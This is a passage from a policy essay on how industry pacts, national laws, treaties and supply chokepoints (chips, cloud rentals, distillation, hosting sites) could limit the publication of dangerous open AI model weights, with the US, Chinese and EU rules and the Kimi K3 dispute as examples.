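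In "We Must Pace the Frontier", his essay of 12 September, Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He meant conversations about joint limits on the pace of development, as Miller (2026) explains in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. By October, AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

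OpenAI took a different position in public, with its policy chief, Chris Lehane, saying the three companies needed no waiver for their current safety talks. That is consistent with Amodei's request, because companies need much less protection to compare safety methods than to agree on limits.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* lists the subjects the exemption would cover as loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Such an exemption would help developers compare evidence about a dangerous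 model, but it would not let them agree to withhold it.

Officials have been unsympathetic to anything wider. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption sounded like "moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law had enough room for safety work and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. A company can ask the department whether it would challenge a specific plan, but a favourable answer would not stop private plaintiffs from suing. Only Congress could protect an agreement to withhold weights against such suits, and the requests so far concern the pace of development rather than the release of weights.

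### Who gains from a pact

The legal dispute reflects a suspicion that leading companies would use a safety agreement to protect their position. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to a few "commercially aligned companies" writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares such rules to an approval process that drug companies design to be so costly that no generic drug could reach the market.

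The worry is strongest for weights, because closed developers already keep theirs private and would give up nothing by promising to withhold them. They would also gain if the promise bound companies that offer free models. Whoever set the threshold for withholding could place it just below a rival's next release. An outside tester and public criteria would reduce that risk.

One reply, from a writer speaking for Anthropic in a post that The Code archived, is that the company's preferred version would control the pace of only the very best models. The writer says this would hurt the leading laboratories' business and help challengers, including open-weight ones.

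That may be a good answer for a pact on the pace of development, but a pact on weights that leaves challengers free to release theirs protects the public only until the first of them catches up. Protecting the public for longer would require binding the challengers too, which is what the critics fear, and would make the pact look more like a cartel to the companies outside it.

The leading developers have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour so that they can cooperate against theft, distillation and other security threats. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it only in return for scheduled open releases. Companies that host models could then compete to offer the released ones, pushing prices towards the cost of computing.

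This trade would weaken the charge that the companies were using safety to suppress free models. It would also let an independent evaluator decide on each release, which removes the unilateralist's curse among participating companies. But the institute's main concern is that Americans publish too little, so the trade rewards publication rather than restraint. To limit releases as well, it would have to let a laboratory keep its protection when a model fails the evaluation, because otherwise the laboratory would have a strong reason to push for a pass. The trade would also leave Chinese developers free to publish anything.

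A pact would be more credible if its members also gave something up, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Closed developers could agree to restrict hosted access to a dangerous capability as well as withhold the weights.

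## The view that governments must set and enforce the limit

An industry pact binds only the companies that sign it, but a government can fine a developer on its territory, refuse it a licence or take it to court without its consent. People who hold this view therefore want governments to decide by law which weights anyone may publish. The United States, China and the European Union have all written rules that cover the weights of advanced models, but none of these rules sets a level of dangerous ability above which publication is banned outright.

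### The American rule of January 2025

The United States tried to set a limit with the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published five days before President Biden left office. It added the weights of the most advanced closed models, as entry 4E091, to the list of goods and technologies that need an export licence. An American company would have needed a licence to send such weights to anyone abroad, with exceptions for companies in 18 low-risk countries and territories that met certain conditions. Foreigners could still have used the models over the internet.

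The threshold was 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model. ChinaTalk (2026) traces the figure to an executive order Biden signed in 2023. Officials feared that models above the threshold would help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and that a thief could instantly copy stolen weights to any country. They also wanted time to develop safety measures for each generation of models before its weights spread worldwide.

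The rule had three exemptions:

- Published weights needed no licence. The Bureau cited NTIA's 2024 report on open models.
- A closed model needed no licence if it was weaker than the strongest model anyone had published.
- A model that someone built by further training a published one needed no licence unless the extra training passed a certain amount. Secondary accounts give different figures for that amount.

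*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the last exemption covered almost every adapted model, because fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original. It also quotes the Bureau, which spared open weights because their benefits "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The word "currently" allowed for a later change.

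An American company that had trained a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have needed a licence to sell the weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to publish them worldwide. If a rival had then published a stronger model, the company could have sold its weights to the Brazilian customer without a licence, so the least cautious developer set the level at which American controls began.

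This made sense for a rule about theft and smuggling, since requiring a licence for something anyone can download achieves nothing. But the rule did nothing to stop developers from publishing weights in the first place. The Bureau began to rescind it on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, so there is no record of how it would have worked.

The US government still has other export powers over closed models, and it used them in June 2026 to restrict two Anthropic models. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

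An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether giving someone access to a hosted model is an export, and notes that the export regulations exempt widely available software. A developer that had published its weights would have a much stronger defence than Anthropic had, even though its model would be harder to control.

### What the First Amendment allows

An American law against publishing weights would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, in which the government stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. Requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a model could count as a prior restraint.

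The closest precedents involve encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. Export rules required the State Department's permission, which it refused for both. According to Lawfare, Bernstein sued and won in a district court, which held that both the paper and the source code were speech. An appeals court later ruled for him too, but it withdrew that opinion and the case ended without a final ruling.

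In 2001, another appeals court ruled on the case of Eric Corley, a hacker magazine publisher who had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted what the program did, regardless of the ideas it expressed.

People disagree about which of these cases model weights resemble. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody learns much by reading a trillion numbers, and people publish weights mainly so that computers can run them. The Lawfare article on Bernstein concludes that there is no general right to distribute weights. Another writer in Lawfare argues that language models are so closely tied to expression that courts should treat them almost as pure speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which fought the export rules on encryption, sees the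 same constitutional problem in limits on AI models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the question is unsettled but still wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections.

If judges treated weights as pure speech, the government would have to show that a ban on releasing them served a compelling interest and restricted as little speech as possible. If judges treated weights more like Corley's program, the government would need an important reason unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the ban could not restrict much more speech than necessary. Preventing a pandemic would be a strong enough reason under either test, but it would be harder to show that the ban was narrow enough.

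A threshold based on tests of dangerous ability would be easier to defend legally than one based on computing power, which would catch harmless large models and miss small dangerous ones. The developer's lawyers would also raise the futility argument, that a ban achieves little if anyone can download a comparable Chinese model.

Something similar happened with the hydrogen-bomb article. In March 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive* magazine from printing it, a rare case of prior restraint by an American court. Six months later a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped its case.

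The Supreme Court has accepted some licensing before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state film censorship board, it said the censor must decide quickly, go to court itself if it wants to block a film, and accept a prompt ruling from a judge. A similar law for weights might give an agency 60 days to test a model, after which the developer could publish unless the agency had persuaded a judge to stop it. That would suit a government with good testers and strong evidence, but not one that wanted to hold back a whole class of models as a precaution.

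### China's draft of October 2026

Chinese developers publish the strongest open weights, so China's rules affect what people can download today more than US rules do. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the list of technologies that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence.

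For a large model, the draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code, architecture and other core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten when the export takes place.

ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached the first condition by 20 October, and that the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ training operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, had reached two trillion parameters, which meets the parameter condition. They could reach that size with fewer training operations because Chinese companies, which are short of chips, often use a design called mixture of experts, in which a very large model activates only a small part of itself for each task.

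The ranking condition is the least predictable. Officials could rank models by overall performance, specialised abilities, number of user requests, safety or training efficiency, and the draft does not specify who would do the ranking. If they ranked by safety, a model could need a licence because it was one of the ten safest in the world. A developer could also avoid the size condition by building a model with just under two trillion parameters.

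None of the three conditions measures how much a model would help someone do harm, though other entries in the draft come closer. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would ban exports of certain technology that writes malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection, and would require a licence for AI tools that find software vulnerabilities and exceed stated benchmarks. It would also ban exports of models trained by companies on what Chinese law calls "core data", the most sensitive category of national information.

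#### Whether publishing weights is an export

Officials have offered a much easier route for open releases. Global Times quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that open-source technology will qualify for automatic licensing, so a company can export it as soon as it registers the export. Technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers would be outside the controls.

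These two promises fit together awkwardly. If a company needs an automatic licence to publish weights, then publishing is an export. But once the weights are public they are exempt, so a company might argue that publishing them takes them out of the system. A model also has no customs declaration, and putting a file on a website differs from selling it to a named foreign buyer. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing.

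The ministry has been clearer about commercial arrangements. A company that installs a restricted model on servers abroad is exporting it, although it may get an automatic licence if it owns the servers. Letting foreigners use the model through an app, a website or a programming interface does not count as an export. The American rule did not restrict hosted access either.

The registration requirement took effect the day the ministries published the draft and will last until the final list replaces it. Companies must register before they transfer a listed technology to a foreign owner, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints the ministry's answers to journalists, which leave companies to judge whether their technology is covered. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026)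 gives licensing a model's weights as an example of something a company must register.

Early practice suggests that the rule covers publication. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a report from a state broadcaster's social media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and foreign licensing by 22 October, six days after the rule took effect. But the report is a friendly account of the government's own policy, and two companies' caution does not settle what the law requires.

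Registration has not stopped large releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out less than three weeks after the requirement took effect. People's Daily reported that it is the largest open model, which would mean it has more than two trillion parameters.

Public comment closed on 15 November. Akin wrote five days later that both the list of technologies and the activities that companies must register were unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still calls the changes a proposal. The delay may encourage releases, since ChinaTalk points out that companies have an incentive to publish large models before the rule is final.

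The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* explains that automatic licensing matters even if officials approve everything now, because a licence is still legally required and the government can delay or refuse it later without a new law. The article argues that safety is probably not the main purpose, since the draft also covers chip design and computing clusters, which carry little risk of misuse. Instead, Beijing seems to want leverage like Washington's.

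If that is right, China has built much of the system needed to limit the release of dangerous weights but may use it for something else. It could block a harmless model during a trade dispute and approve a dangerous one that was winning foreign users.

### American tests and European powers

The voluntary American tests come from an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. Under it, companies can submit their most advanced models for government review. The Straits Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials told American AI companies in a closed meeting on 4 August that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt (*China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*).

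The officials could hardly have made a Chinese company submit a model before release. But they could have tested each model as soon as it came out, so that American hospitals, banks and software makers would at least have known what to prepare for. CAISI did test GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so the government can do this when it wants to.

The decision also affects American companies' incentives, because a closed developer that volunteers for review accepts delay and scrutiny that its open-weight rivals in China avoid. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it completed its process. That is a fair objection to fixed thresholds, since computing thresholds have become outdated quickly, but a weaker one to an agency that can update its tests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed something like that, an independent body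 modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers, in which companies would have a significant say.

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Under its AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork but not from these duties. The Act also covers foreign companies that offer their models in the EU.

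These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, and ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. If a developer breaks the rules or refuses such a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

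The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the American and Chinese ones, so it covers the largest Chinese models on ChinaTalk's figures.

| Rule | Models covered | Published weights | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American export entry 4E091 | Closed models above 10²⁶ operations | No licence needed | Rescinded in May 2025 |
| China's draft list | 10²⁶ operations, two trillion parameters or a top-ten rank | Automatic licence; exempt once public | Draft, with registration already in force |
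| EU AI Act | Presumed risk above 10²⁵ operations | Full safety duties | Commission can enforce |

Nobody can recall published weights, so the Commission's powers are useful mainly before release, when a developer that expects a fine may test more carefully or keep the model private.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €300 million could pay at most €15 million. A popular open model can raise a start-up's value by far more than that, and the Commission may struggle to collect anything from a company with no business in Europe.

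### Why states stay outside

Each government has authority over only some developers, so a limit that protects the public has to bind several governments. Governments may refuse to join a treaty for different reasons, and the treaty would need to treat them differently.

Some governments do not want a limit. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's term for AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also said the technology had some bad elements and needed watching. An unwilling government might change its mind after an accident or an election, or if staying outside put it at a serious disadvantage.

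Others gain from openness. ChinaTalk describes how Chinese companies publish weights partly to win trust and users abroad. Tech Policy Press quotes Xi Jinping telling a conference in July that countries must encourage open source, though he also called for AI to stay secure and controllable. Countries that mostly use foreign models gain too. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes how Indian businesses run DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own infrastructure, which gives them more control over costs and data. Under a strict limit, India would lose cheap models, while most of the companies keeping their weights private would be American or Chinese. India would have a reasonable claim to something in return, such as guaranteed hosted access at a low price.

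A state that agrees to a limit may also be unable to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy restricted American chips. A developer could similarly move to a country without a limit. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities still had the deal reversed, so a large state can sometimes reach a company that leaves. If a developer moves to a small state, that state may have no staff who can test an advanced model, and it may welcome the jobs.

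The same state can have several of these problems. The United States does not want an international limit, and a future administration that wanted one might lose in court. The European Union is willing to act and has the law to do so, but it has little power over a company in Beijing that sells nothing in Europe.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The two largest AI powers would have to act together, as the figures for early December show. If the United States alone had banned the publication of models scoring above 320 on the index that Raschka uses, Amazon could not have published Ergo, but anyone could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337. If China alone had imposed the ban, people could still have downloaded Ergo, which scores 323. Either government, acting alone, would have blocked its own companies' releases with little or no reduction in danger. If both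 had acted, neither country's developers could have published anything above 320.

The US and Chinese governments now talk about AI. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

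Bessent said in November that the dialogue now existed. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he also said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, but he did not announce any results.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. Neither leader is reported to have promised anything about open weights.

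There are several steps the dialogue could take on weights, and they differ in how much each side would have to give up:

- They could compare tests, which would cost each side little.
- They could give each other notice before a developer in either country publishes a model that does well on dangerous tasks. The incident channel could carry the message.
- They could adopt the same threshold and each enforce it against their own developers for as long as the other did.

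Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing everywhere is closest to the last of these. *Superintelligence Strategy* supports a similar idea by comparing advanced AI with nuclear material, which rival powers have cooperated to keep from terrorists even while threatening each other. The comparison works best for biological weapons, since a pandemic would not stop at a border. It works less well for cyberattacks, because a government may expect them to hurt its rival more than itself.

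China's public position leaves some room for such a deal. ITHome quotes the ministry as saying that China wants to work with other countries on the risks of AI technology spreading and getting out of control. The draft list would also give Beijing the legal power to keep its side of the deal by refusing automatic licences for models above the agreed threshold.

The US government has no equivalent power over publication. To make the same promise, it would need a new law that could survive a First Amendment challenge. China would be unwise to restrict its companies in exchange for an American promise that a court might cancel.

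Checking compliance would be easier than in most arms control. Testers could measure a published model within days, whereas inspectors may take years to find a secret weapons programme. But a breach would be irreversible by the time anyone saw it. A government could let a company release a model and call it a leak, or somebody could post the weights anonymously. The parties would need rules on protecting unreleased weights, and probably a penalty that applied whether or not the state admitted fault.

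Mutual suspicion would be just as hard to deal with. China could suspect, as critics of an industry pact do, that the real purpose was to protect companies that sell closed models. Americans could suspect that Beijing wanted foreigners to depend on hosted Chinese services, which the draft list leaves unrestricted.

### How the Montreal Protocol dealt with holdouts

The Montreal Protocol faced a similar problem, because a country that stayed outside the treaty could keep making cheap ozone-damaging refrigerants and sell them to everyone else. To discourage countries from staying outside, the treaty restricted trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect in 1989, and had to stop exporting the chemicals to them from 1993. Later measures extended the import ban to products containing the chemicals, such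 as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-member that could show it was keeping to the limits was exempt from these bans.

These measures grow stronger as more countries join. Suppose a country gains 3 by staying outside and loses 0.5 for each member that stops trading with it. With five members it loses 2.5, so it stays outside. With seven it loses 3.5, so it joins, which adds to the pressure on the next country. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade measures had this effect on the treaty, so that countries that would rather have left it to others wanted to join once enough others had.

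Besides setting penalties, the treaty gave poorer countries ten extra years to meet the limits. China and India still stayed out at first because they expected to need many refrigerators and thought richer countries had caused the damage. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay for the switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. When Russia said in the mid-1990s that it could not meet its deadline, other governments helped pay to close its factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000. By 2009 every country in the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

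A treaty on weights could copy much of this. Members could bar a company from selling AI services in their markets if it published a model above the threshold, and exempt companies from non-member states that kept to the limit. A fund could pay for hosted access in countries that would otherwise rely on open weights, and train testers where governments had none.

The threat of lost sales would affect some Chinese developers more than others, since a company that earns nearly all its money in China would lose little. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Chinese developers are increasingly looking for customers abroad, and that Z.ai offers its models through Amazon's cloud service.

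Weights are harder to control than refrigerants for two reasons. Customs officers can seize refrigerants at the border, although smugglers moved a good deal of them in the 1990s, but they can't seize a file that a user downloads at home. More importantly, damage to the ozone layer grew with the quantity that non-members produced, so the treaty achieved most of its effect while some countries were still outside it. A country with 5 per cent of production caused about 5 per cent of the new damage, whereas a single developer that refuses to withhold its weights can supply everyone.

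A treaty on weights could not wait 20 years for the last country to join. Its members would need to get every country with a capable developer to join before any of those developers reached the threshold, which is easier while few countries have such developers. Their trade penalty would also have to take effect before a release, so it would have to restrict what a developer needs to build and sell a model. Members already control much of that, including the most advanced chips and the largest cloud services.

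## Enforcing a limit through chips, cloud services and hosting sites

Relatively few companies supply the equipment and services needed to train or run a very large AI model. People who favour controlling this supply argue that these companies, and the governments that regulate them, can restrain a developer that has signed no agreement to withhold its weights and faces no law against publishing them.

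The strongest case for this view turns Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule around. A developer needs several inputs at once, so it is enough to refuse it any one of them. Where several suppliers sell the same input, though, the developer can go to the least strict. If sᵢⱼ is the strictness of supplier i of input j, the protection everyone gets is:

G = maxⱼ minᵢ sᵢⱼ

Suppose two companies sell input A, with strictness 5 and 2, and only one company sells input B, with strictness 4. The developer can buy A from the laxer company, which lowers that input's protection to 2, but must still satisfy the seller of B, so G is 4. One strict supplier can therefore protect everyone if no one else sells the same input.

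An imperfect restriction can still help by reducing the number of capable developers. If eight rivals were each 20 per cent likely to publish within a year, and a chip shortage kept four of them below the threshold, the chance that nobody published that year would rise from 17 to 41 per cent. The average wait for the first release would rise from about seven months to about 13.

| Chokepoint | Who controls it | Whom it reaches | Stage it stops | How fast it acts | What it cannot reach |
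|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | A few Dutch, Japanese and American companies and their governments | Chip factories, and developers that depend on them | Training | Years | Machines already installed |
| Advanced chips | Nvidia and a few rivals, under American export rules | Mainly Chinese developers | Training | Months | Chips already delivered or smuggled, and Chinese-made chips |
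| Large cloud clusters | Cloud companies and their governments | Developers that rent | Training | Days | Developers with their own chips, and Chinese clouds |
| Closed models' answers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and resellers | Developers that train on the answers | Training | Minutes for each account | Answers already saved, and open models |
| Hosting sites | Hugging Face, Alibaba's ModelScope and others | Most people who download models | Publication in part, then spread | Minutes | Private copies and other sites |
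| Servers for very large models | Cloud companies and owners of servers | Users without their own servers | Use | Minutes for each customer | Well-funded misusers, and smaller models |

### Chips and the machines that make them

Nvidia has more than half of the market for AI data centre processors, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and it prints the finest circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. If governments stop ASML from selling to a country, factories there can keep running the machines they have, so developers notice the shortage only years later. A ban on chips affects developers within months.

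The US government allows Nvidia to sell some of its H200 chips to Chinese companies but not its newer Blackwell chips, as 段 reports in *Kimi K3太強引來調查！白宮控月之暗面違規使用輝達GB300晶片*. In May the Commerce Department reminded exporters that the limits also apply when a Chinese company takes delivery outside China.

The limits seem to have had an effect. According to estimates reported by ChinaTalk, the largest Chinese training runs had used only about a fifth of 10²⁶ operations. How long this delays a developer depends on how quickly the computing needed for training falls. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a developer limited to a fifth of the computing would match a 10²⁶-operation model about 19 months later. Their range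 of 5 to 14 months per halving gives a delay of 12 to 33 months.

Chinese developers have done much better than that, since Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro only three months behind the best closed model. Moonshot AI may have used more computing than the estimates, which predate K3.1 Pro, suggest. It may also have found more efficient methods or learned from stronger models.

As training takes less computing, it also comes within reach of developers that nobody thought to restrict. Suppose a Blackwell chip averages 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Training a 10²⁶-operation model on 1,000 such chips would take more than three years. If the computing needed kept halving every eight months, after four years the same performance would take 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and the 1,000 chips would finish in under three weeks. A chip limit therefore delays each capability more reliably than it prevents it.

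American chip rules also restrict developers by nationality, whereas the weakest-link problem depends on how cautious developers are. A Chinese company that tests its models carefully faces the same limits as one that does not, while Amazon can buy all the chips it can afford and publish what it likes.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a closely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China (2026). On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of breaking American rules to build K3. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports claims that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product, had used similar servers in Thailand, "likely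 to train its AI models", and had trained K3 on answers from Fable.

Kratsios published no evidence with the accusation, as Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026) noted. The Straits Times later reported that it was unclear how many Blackwell chips the government thought Moonshot had. Hamit (2026) reported in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that Moonshot had not replied publicly by the next day. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims completely baseless.

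Selling Blackwell servers to a Chinese company requires an American licence. The company may not need one to rent time on servers in Thailand, because the rules give American regulators little authority over remote access, according to UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe*, which summarises a CNBC report.

More specific evidence appeared in November. Bloomberg obtained financing documents describing an August contract for Moonshot to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300, another Blackwell chip, in the western Chinese city of Qingyang (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). The servers' owner was a Beijing company that describes itself as a drone distributor, and it had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcohol. Moonshot disputed the documents and said it had no business relationship with the owner. Nvidia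 and Super Micro, which makes the servers, said they did not do business with the companies involved. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot.

Even if the documents are accurate, this contract cannot explain how Moonshot trained K3, because Moonshot had published the model before August. The contract is also too small. The servers would normally hold eight chips each, or 256 in all. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, they would need about two and a half years for a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations. They would be much more useful for running a finished model.

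The contract was worth about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg estimated was 350 per cent above the American rate. At 4.5 times the price, a buyer gets 22 per cent of the computing for the same money. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of restricted chips into China, so the limits mainly make the chips more expensive there rather than keeping them out.

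### Renting a large cluster

A developer that cannot buy chips can rent them. Large rentals should be easier to stop than smuggling, because the chips stay with a known owner who can end the contract. Training with 10²⁶ operations is also hard to hide from that owner, because at the speed assumed above it would take about 145 days on 8,000 Blackwell chips, or 58 days on 20,000.

Those numbers are close to what Moonshot has reportedly used or looked for. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips, though the run would take longer if these are older chips. CNBC's sources said Moonshot had discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe. Two of the sources said it wanted the chips for serving users, and one also knew of an interest in training.

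Chips that are running models for customers cannot train new ones at the same time, and in July Moonshot paused new subscriptions so that it could serve existing subscribers. A limit on rentals can therefore slow training even if the developer would use the rented servers only to run finished models, because it then has to serve customers with its own chips.

On 6 November, Hess (2026) wrote in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that American law did not stop cloud companies from selling computing power to Chinese companies. The tighter rules that Tom's Hardware describes may narrow this gap. In January, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud access, but the Senate has not passed it.

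Chinese cloud services would remain out of reach, and their capacity is growing. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than three million of Nvidia's new RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards in October, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*. Chinese companies also design their own processors, and Global Times presented MiniMax's M4 as an AI model for Chinese chips. Each developer that learns to train well on domestic hardware permanently escapes limits enforced through foreign chips, and export bans give it a reason to try.

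### Training on a closed model's answers

To distil a stronger model, a developer asks it many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This copies some of the stronger model's abilities without the weights leaving the owner's servers. A company that withholds its weights but sells access to everyone may therefore be helping a less cautious rival build the kind of model it was afraid to publish.

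Anthropic has accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models. Kratsios said Moonshot had built an internal platform that could switch quickly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Before he spoke, a Moonshot executive had denied that K3 was a distilled copy, crediting original changes to its design, according to 聯合新聞網's *美點名「月之暗面」竊取技術 指控「蒸餾」Anthropic資料*. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence.

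The dates partly support the doubters. Fable was offline for 18 days from 12 June, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, which left little time to collect Fable's answers and train on them. But Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, and Anthropic's complaint was about its models in general. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said officials were finding the watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that can carry over into a model trained on it. Finding one would be good evidence of copying but would not show how much the copying helped.

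Distillation cannot replace ordinary training. At 1,500 words each, the 3.4 million exchanges would contain about five billion words, while large models first train on trillions. The exchanges are more useful for teaching particular skills to a model that has already learned the basics. Anthropic said the accounts targeted coding, reasoning and the use of tools and computers. According to a State Department cable quoted in 世界新聞網's *白宮指控「月之暗面」Kimi K3 違規使用Nvidia晶片*, distilled models look comparable on selected benchmarks but do not match the original's full performance. This gap reduces the danger only if the missing abilities are the dangerous ones.

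Companies control this chokepoint better than most, since they can close a suspicious account in minutes or keep a model off general sale, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Governments can add penalties. Bessent threatened sanctions and a trade blacklist, and both houses of Congress are considering bills to punish improper distillation. Such threats could matter to Moonshot if they frighten investors, because it plans to sell shares in Hong Kong early next year. But these penalties are for taking American technology. Bessent said the government supports open-source AI, and a company that built a dangerous model without taking that technology could publish it without facing any of them.

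No company can take back answers that a rival has saved. A developer can also learn from a strong open model on its own machines, where nobody else can monitor the questions. Once somebody has published weights like K3's, restricting access to closed models matters only for abilities that open models lack.

### Sites that host weights

On 3 September Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the largest model-hosting site, for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that more than 18 million people use the site to share over three million models. He promised that it would keep supporting open-weight models "from every model builder". The Indian Express expects competition authorities in the United States and Europe to examine the purchase.

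If the deal goes through, Nvidia will have a large share of two of the points where a limit could be enforced. Nvidia backed July's open letter and profits from open models, so a government would probably have to order it to restrict them. In the United States, such an order would raise the same free-speech questions as a ban on publication.

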